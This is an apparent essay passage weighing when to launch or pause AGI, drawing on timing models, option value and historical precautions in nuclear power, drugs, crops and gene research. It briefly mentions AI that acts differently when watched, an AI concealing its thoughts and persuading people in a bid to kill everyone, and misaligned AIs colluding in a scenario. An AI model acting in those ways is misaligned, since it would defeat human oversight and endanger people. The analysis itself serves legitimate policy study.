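Nobody can be sure which value of γ to use. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers values from 0.7 to 2, a range that it says comfortably covers reasonable estimates in the literature. It warns that the usual method takes a number describing how individuals trade consumption now against consumption later and uses it to decide how much extinction risk humanity should accept, though these preferences might be quite different. Like Bostrom's model, Jones's treats the death of 10 per cent of people as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits.

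The first two models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

Spending money can also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, since American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. If the spending removed the risk, this would justify spending about 5 per cent of national income each year for 20 years. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. An earlier draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its income to deal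 with a death risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has good reason to pay for a great deal of safety testing, even if a long delay would deprive them of too many years of life.

### If future generations count

Many commenters on LessWrong objected most strongly to leaving out future generations. One pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify risking extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's first model would have favoured people in the Middle Ages accepting a 96 per cent chance of extinction in return for a 4 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years. If they had accepted, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

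Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct as it stands, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it helps to examine the parts separately. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. They are right, and even a little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

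Bostrom had earlier argued for giving future people full weight. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of that time, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. By the same arithmetic, a one-percentage-point reduction is worth a delay of almost ten million years.

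This assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, as in the earlier example, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk, and the delay must reduce the danger from AI by at least that much. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, the timing formula uses the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, *b*, in place of the ordinary death rate, and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI falls to *b*/(*b* + *r*). With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, that is about 0.9 per cent, which takes 29 years to reach from 20 per cent. If progress slowed to 2 per cent a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk fell to about 5 per cent.

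But counting future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's second model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI would double the length of every future life, someone who counts all those lives equally could accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction. That result holds only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If waiting can make AI safer, later generations can have the longer lives with a lower risk of extinction.

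In these timing models, neither view supports a permanent ban if safety research keeps reducing the risk, because the risk eventually falls low enough that launching is better. The views differ on how long to wait. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay is eight months on Bostrom's assumptions, about ten years at the actual death rate, and 29 years for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

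## What precaution did in nuclear power, medicine, crops and gene research

Models of delaying AGI rely on guesses about what people would lose, because nobody has delayed it yet. But governments have restricted many other technologies, and economists have estimated how many people died as a result. There is also a long record of harm that followed when governments ignored early warnings, and one case in which scientists halted some of their own experiments until they had agreed how to do them safely.

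### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) examined whether people died because they could no longer afford to keep warm. Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, so the researchers could compare deaths at similar temperatures in 21 large cities. People used less electricity where it had become more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimate that the price increases caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

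Neidell and colleagues concluded that the closures had contributed to more deaths than the accident. Almost none of the accident deaths they counted came from radiation. About 1,200 people died because of the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The comparison also leaves out the main reason for closing the other reactors, which was to prevent another accident. When a journal published the study in 2021, it had a new title and the abstract no longer made the comparison, though the finding about cold weather remained.

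Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates what replaced them, using hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict what each power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. It estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

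In a 2020 draft, Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher figure of $12 billion a year, including the cost of more than 1,100 deaths. They estimated that Germany lost 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year and that plants burning hard coal replaced more than half of it. They valued the pollution deaths at $8.7 billion a year using the plants' reported emissions, but at $4.3 billion using air monitors near the plants. The number of deaths is therefore quite uncertain. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the total at 24,000 deaths.

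Even on assumptions that favour closure, Germany paid about three times what the protection from accidents was worth. The draft cites an estimate that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Using the highest of those figures and the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) a year, closing the ten reactors would break even if it prevented one such accident every 220 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years.

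This is strong evidence against that policy but weaker evidence against precaution in general, because the German government did not apply the same caution to coal, which was already known to kill people through air pollution. If it had closed coal plants first, the result could have been very different.

### Golden rice

Scientists developed a prototype of golden rice in 1999 by adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make common infections fatal. Wesseler and Zilberman estimate in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that the delay in approving the rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

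Wesseler and Zilberman took earlier estimates of the rice's health benefits, assumed that its use would have spread along an S-shaped curve, and added up the benefits that people missed, rather than counting deaths. They then reasoned that if the government knew the benefits and still waited, it must have expected some further cost from approval. They calculated that, allowing for the value of waiting for more information, this cost had to be at least $199 million a year to explain the delay. They attribute it to the political strength of the rice's opponents.

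The weak point is the assumption that the rice was ready. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that breeders were still struggling to produce golden rice that yielded as much as ordinary varieties. If so, opponents were not responsible for all of the delay. But regulation can also slow breeding. For example, regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that developers use as markers, and removing those genes takes considerable time. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their critics that "misguided regulations" had still caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

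The later history is clearer. Regulators in the Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, relying on the precautionary principle. By then breeding problems were no longer the main obstacle. However, each further year of delay probably did less harm than in the 1990s, because far fewer children were dying from a lack of vitamin A.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that never arrived

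A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing the application to sell it. She thought the safety evidence was poor and worried about reports of nerve damage in adults, though she did not know that the drug harmed unborn children.

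Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended automatic approval for drugs the FDA had not objected to in time. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared that with how many they did introduce. The number had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16, and in his model, the law accounted for nearly all of the fall. He estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on medicines.

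A before-and-after comparison can make a law seem responsible for changes that would have happened anyway. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests the American rules roughly doubled the cost of finding a new drug, a large effect but much smaller than the American decline alone would indicate.

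The thalidomide case and Peltzman's study concern different rules, though they are often set against each other. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under a 1938 law that required evidence of safety. Peltzman mainly objected to the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added later, so Kelsey and Peltzman could both be right.

After 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator could speed up review by hiring more reviewers without rushing them.

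### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds to the agency's earlier collection of cases in which governments acted too late. In 1925 American experts warned that adding lead to petrol would damage people's health. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, although an equally effective alcohol additive was available. When countries phased it out decades later, the lead in children's blood fell quickly. In Japan, doctors identified a disease in Minamata in 1956 and traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The factory kept using the process that released mercury until 1968, and by 2011 the government had recognised 2,273 victims.

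The ozone treaty shows governments acting in time. British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing that CFCs had caused the hole. At first the treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened this to a complete phase-out as the evidence grew and companies developed substitutes. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

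That figure, like the German one, comes from a model. But the chemistry is well understood, and the harm avoided is so large that even a several-fold error would hardly matter.

### How many alarms were false

The agency's first volume, in 2001, contained 14 cases in which governments had ignored warnings, and none in which they had overreacted. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of overreaction and judged none of them suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, then searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and accepted only four:

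- The American government vaccinated millions of people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.
- Regulators restricted the sweetener saccharin.
- They also restricted the irradiation of food.
- Officials took action against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

About a third of the other cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled. Some of the rest led to no regulation. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, for example, was false, but no government restricted the vaccine because of it. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms "is misplaced".

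Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that critics of precaution have often chosen bad examples. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the 88 were a list of complaints, not a sample of precautions. The definition is also strict, since a case counts only if there is high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk, which is very hard to show. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

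More importantly, an alarm about a real but small risk cannot count as false, however much harm the response does. Reactors can melt down, so the alarm behind the German phase-out would not count as false even if the phase-out killed a thousand people a year. An alarm about a drug's rare side effect would not count either, even if it led to a rule that delayed a good drug. The review therefore leaves out the kind of mistake that the economists measured.

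A fairer test would choose the cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. Allan Mazur's book came closer to this, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had picked out, and judged them a generation later. But Lawless followed no strict criteria in choosing them, and a list of controversies leaves out any danger that never reached the newspapers.

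### The pause on recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for a temporary halt to AGI work comes from the early years of genetic engineering. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Other genetic research continued.

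In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the pause. They had not shown that the experiments were safe, but they had agreed on a scheme that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weakened to survive outside. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing the rules a few years later, as the work went on without causing outbreaks.

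The pause did not delay progress much. Scientists had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The case shows that a pause can end without causing a long delay, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster, because the feared epidemics now look very unlikely.

Some of the conditions that made the pause in gene research possible are missing for AGI. Berg pointed out in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors had commercial interests to protect. AI companies have far more money at stake. The pause also covered only open research. It could not have stopped Biopreparat, a secret organisation that the Soviet Union set up in 1974 and that went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

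The greatest difference between gene research and AI is in containment. Researchers could test whether a weakened bacterium survived in an animal's gut, and watching the bacterium could not change how it behaved. An AI system might behave differently when watched, so a conference like Asilomar could agree on levels of containment for AI without knowing whether they would hold.

### Those who would make innovation the default

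Several writers have drawn a general rule from the harm precaution has done. Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement, which aims to overcome human limits with technology, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and requires people who want to restrict a technology to count what everyone loses without it, keep measures proportionate, and give known risks priority over hypothetical ones. Much of this resembles the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle. The main difference is that More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction.

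In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with most problems if and when they appear. He says a society that bases its policy on worst cases will never get the best outcomes. His main example is the internet, which American officials chose in the 1990s not to license or regulate heavily.

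Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied the argument to AI in a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. They list ten ways in which the precautionary principle holds AI back, including slower development, higher prices, less economic growth and weaker national security. Most of the list concerns ordinary commercial systems, for which the argument is reasonable. If a program that screens loan applications makes bad decisions, people can notice, sue the lender and change the program. Unlike Jarvis and colleagues' work on nuclear power, however, the paper does not measure the effects it lists.

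Thierer accepts that precaution can be justified when there is a compelling case that catastrophic and irreversible harm will happen. His disagreement with people who want to restrict AGI is therefore largely about this requirement for a compelling case. The success of the internet does not help settle it, because hardly anyone in the 1990s had a plausible argument that the internet might kill everyone.

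### What carries over to AGI

Neither set of cases shows how often precaution is worthwhile, because a count of successes and failures would mostly reflect how people chose the cases. The European Environment Agency mostly collected warnings that had proved right, the economists chose policies whose costs were large enough to measure, and golden rice became famous because its supporters thought the delay scandalous.

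None of these cases involved a harm that would have left no one to learn from it. Congress rewrote the drug laws after thalidomide, and governments tightened the ozone treaty after they learned of the ozone hole. Thierer's advice to deal with problems as they appear works for mistakes like these, even terrible ones, but not for extinction. The average result of precaution in drugs or crops therefore helps little in deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction, though it helps a good deal in deciding whether to delay an AI system that reads medical scans.

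The measured harms still show that regulators should find out what people will use in place of a restricted technology. Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, which was worse. During a pause on AGI, people would mostly use existing AI, so a pause would be less likely to cause new harm in this way. The loss would be more like the one from delaying golden rice, because people would go without a benefit they had never had. Such losses are easy to overlook because the people affected rarely know about them.

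The Asilomar rules were loosened and the ozone treaty was tightened as evidence came in, while Germany's closing dates for its reactors did not depend on what inspectors found. A pause on AGI could follow the first two examples only if its terms specified in advance which results would end it and which would extend it.

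## Waiting in order to learn

Governments don't need maximin or any other worst-case rule to justify pausing work on AGI until certain results come in. When a step is irreversible and people will know more about its consequences later, waiting can be the better choice even if the step looks worthwhile today.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about land. A society that leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. If people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary cost–benefit analysis misses. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related idea based on people's dislike of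 risk. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies even to someone who cares only about the average result. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more, as the OECD explains in its guidance on cost–benefit analysis.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI is safe. Building it yields 100 points if it is safe and 0 if it causes extinction. Never building it yields 30. Waiting subtracts 5 points and reveals for certain whether AGI is safe. Unlike the delay in the earlier tables, waiting here leaves people free never to build it.

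| | AGI is safe (80%) | AGI is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Never build | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, then build only if safe | 95 | 25 | 81 |

Waiting is slightly better than building now or never building. Without the option to wait, building now would be the better choice. In the one case in five where AGI is dangerous, waiting saves the 30 points that life without AGI is worth. That is 6 points on average, so waiting is worthwhile if its drawbacks total less than 6 points.

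Waiting helps in this example only because building AGI is irreversible. If people could switch off a dangerous AGI and go back to life without it, they could build it, find out whether it is dangerous, and average 86 points without waiting.

The result also depends on how much waiting reveals. If it exposes a real danger only half the time, people will build a dangerous AGI in one case out of ten. Waiting then averages 78 points, after subtracting 5 for the delay, while building now averages 80. False alarms lower the average for waiting too. If waiting always exposed a real danger but led people to reject a safe AGI one time in fifty, it would average just under 80. But people can also use the time to make AGI safer. If waiting revealed only half the dangers but engineers could repair half of those they found, it would average 81.5 and again be better than building now.

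More generally, let *p* be the chance that AGI is dangerous, *d* the chance that waiting reveals a real danger, *V* the value of never building and *c* the cost of waiting. Without false alarms or repairs, waiting beats building now when

*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*.

This calculation uses a probability, which the worst-case rules were meant to avoid, but a rough one may be enough. If waiting provides perfect information but lowers the payoff by 5 points, it is the best of the three options for any *p* between about 17 and 93 per cent. Gamma-maximin would also select waiting for someone who considers any probability from 1 to 50 per cent reasonable. People who think the danger is small should give up much less for the information. Perfect information is worth 0.9 points at the AI experts' median of 3 per cent, and about 0.1 at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

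### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

Sunstein turned option value into a version of the precautionary principle that he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. In the example above, the premium is 5 points and the option is worth 6.

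The principle does not require regulators to keep the option open no matter what is lost by waiting. It also requires some account of what "irreversible" means, and Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, admits that the idea is poorly defined. Time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in a sense. Deaths from disease during a pause on AGI are as permanent as any others.

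Option value, however, depends on whether a choice stays open. A year's pause causes losses that nobody can recover, but afterwards people can still choose whether to build AGI. They no longer have that choice once they launch an AGI that nobody can switch off. The deaths during the pause count against waiting, and may well be reason enough not to wait. The asymmetry would disappear if a pause also closed off a choice, for instance because it became permanent or because a careless rival used the time to build AGI first.

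Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting to learn more does not always favour caution. They considered damage that builds up as people consume, as with greenhouse gases. People who expect better information have a reason to limit emissions now, because they cannot undo them later. But they also have a reason to be less cautious, because they will be better able to adjust later. For a standard family of preferences, the prospect of learning more justifies extra caution today only if γ, which Jones also uses to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is below 1. Most of the range that economists consider reasonable lies above 1.

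Their result is a real objection to restricting AI because of harms that build up slowly, since society could cut back later if those harms proved serious. It is a much weaker objection to delaying an AGI that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to adjust.

### Adopting AI one sector at a time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" occurs at a random time, and some of the sectors using the new technology at that moment cannot switch back. The disaster does more damage if the technology has become more capable.

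The government in the model has no special aversion to risk, so it moves a sector to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Sectors where the technology could do little harm switch early, and the most dangerous ones switch last. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

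In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, on average after 20 years. The damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows faster, by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

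If a technology brings faster growth, that can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more capable, so a disaster would do more damage. It also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. When the possible damage is small compared with output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Waiting therefore gives up almost nothing in the early years, and in the slower-growing case the model's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. A technology that was already much more productive would spread sooner. The disaster in the model also leaves the economy running, and many sectors recover completely. The model is therefore a better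 guide to using AI in schools or banks than to building superintelligence, which could endanger every sector at once even if only one company used it.

Private firms in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge to set the rates. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a simpler policy they call a regulatory sandbox. It lets firms choose freely where the potential harm is low but bans the most dangerous uses until a fixed date. In their basic model, a well-chosen sandbox always does better than leaving firms alone.

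### Whether waiting teaches anything

All these arguments assume that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher considered "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the same about AI. In their model, society learns of a coming disaster just as quickly whether no sector uses the new technology or all of them do. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might be informative, which could make it worth trying the technology in a few sectors first.

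The asteroid YR4 is an almost perfect case of independent learning. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a roughly 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use YR4 to explain what they mean by a speculative risk, one that further research might show to be zero. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, in this category. But nobody can observe a superintelligence until someone builds one, whereas observing YR4 did not bring it any closer.

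Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks the evidence that would settle several of the most basic disputes about AI will come too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He says he is "not claiming precision" and means the figure to show that these disputes remain unresolved.

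In an interview that Tom Reed summarised, the speaker accepts that AI companies' safety plans might work but notes that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Methods that control these models may fail on a system that can outwit its testers.

However, Irving's claim also weakens the case for waiting in order to learn. If the disputes will remain unresolved until superintelligence exists, a pause will not resolve them, and *d* in the formula above would be low. With *p* at 50 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is still worthwhile if it exposes a real danger at least one time in three. With *p* at 20 per cent, it would have to do so at least five times in six. Irving's case for a pause therefore relies more on the size of the danger than on how much people would learn, unless researchers can use the time to make AGI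 safer.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, also rejects waiting for certainty. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a Covid-19 pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. By the time anyone could have proved those assumptions, it would have been too late to prevent the pandemic. The example shows that demanding certainty can use up the time in which people could act. It does not show that alarms are usually right, and the group admits that others, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

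The opposite view is that people learn mostly by building and using systems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in its makers' tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Further testing by its makers might never have revealed the problem. Self-driving cars also improved through use, because each improvement let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because developers could expand the trials only as fast as safety allowed.

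If we learn about a technology mainly by using it, governments might do better to respond to harm as it appears, as Thierer advises. In a model of regulation under uncertainty, the economist Joshua Gans finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Responding after the harm would work for the sepsis program, but not for a system whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

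A compromise is to learn from weaker systems first. Suppose, in the example, that people can build a limited AGI by giving up 2 points. Studying it exposes any danger in the full version nine times out of ten, but the limited version itself has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. This plan averages about 82.5 points, more than either building the full version now or waiting with perfect information. If the limited version's own risk is above about 4 per cent, building the full version now has the higher average. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on similar reasoning. The best time to pause depends on how dangerous the weaker systems are and how reliably their behaviour predicts that of stronger ones.

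Governments that expect to learn the most just before the dangerous step must be able to stop quickly when the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not one is optimistic about the technology. With earlier technologies, decades often passed between a breakthrough and its widespread use, but AI's capabilities improve within months. A government that has already trained inspectors and agreed with other countries on how to verify a halt has something like Sunstein's option, without yet having stopped anyone's research.

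### Measures that help whichever forecast is right

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty, but they don't think this requires holding AI back. They expect AI to be a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, that transforms society over decades while people remain in control. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, but argue that drastic restrictions meant to contain superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, partly by concentrating the market in a few companies. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning steps taken now to help society cope with unexpected developments.

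Kapoor and Narayanan's fullest account is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay that defines resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When self-spreading programs called worms began causing billions of dollars of damage on the internet, companies paid people to report security flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired faults faster. Governments did not respond to the worms by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years. They are free to anyone, and defenders now rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power companies to get similar help against attacks that use AI.

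To guard against biological weapons, they propose that suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology products, that governments track dangerous materials, and that trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. If a supplier refuses to make the genetic material for a dangerous virus, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system designed the virus. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* adds protective equipment and systems for cleaning indoor air, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

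Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI can last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading systems within months. A government that relied on preventing the spread of dangerous systems would have to control more and more research, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make those controls fail. They are more favourable to testing systems before release, which can give defenders time to prepare.

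Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected part of it. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it repeatedly with long, open-ended projects. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. If these tests work, they could give early warning without requiring anyone to stop using AI first.

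Resilience has the advantage that people can agree on it without agreeing about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, supports many of the same policies, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. But a measure that helps in every case doesn't help a government choose between licensing, pausing and continuing, because it can be added to any of them. Some forms of resilience also depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that encouraging open-source AI would help society manage AI if it is a normal technology, but might release a superintelligence that nobody could control.

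The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) objects in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because he thinks other measures might reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level. The AI Futures Project adds that using AI to defend against AI fails if the defenders' systems are misaligned too. In one of its scenarios, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for protection, and the two AIs make a deal with each other instead.

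"Meaningless" is too strong, because some of these measures could prevent a catastrophe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of Irving's essay, he thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to help it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating many copies or agents. Better computer security would make the hacking harder, and screening could keep the system from obtaining a virus. Resilience also directly addresses Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, since a society with sound power grids and hospitals is less likely to collapse after a shock.

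Waiting in order to learn is a much weaker answer to decisive risk. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that when computer worms were new, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Defenders later caught up by using what they had learned from the attacks, which was possible only because the attacks had left them and nearly everything else intact.

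## Who should have to prove what

People cannot learn from the failure of an AGI that kills them, so someone has to supply evidence about its safety beforehand. Many who worry about AGI say the burden of proof should fall on its developers. That slogan runs together four questions:

- Who must produce the evidence?
- Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
- How strong must the evidence be?
- Who judges it?

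Strictly, the burden of proof determines only who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. A law might make a company pay for safety tests but let it release the system unless the tests show danger. The company then has to produce the evidence, but the public loses if that evidence is inconclusive. A law might also place the burden on the company but set the standard so low that any test report meets it, or let the company judge its own tests.

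AI companies already accept part of the burden of proof voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that they were capable enough to need them. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would reveal dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for stricter safeguards, but they still released the products, and nobody outside the companies had to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

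### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by stopping a safe system or by allowing a dangerous one. When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines which mistake the regulator risks making.

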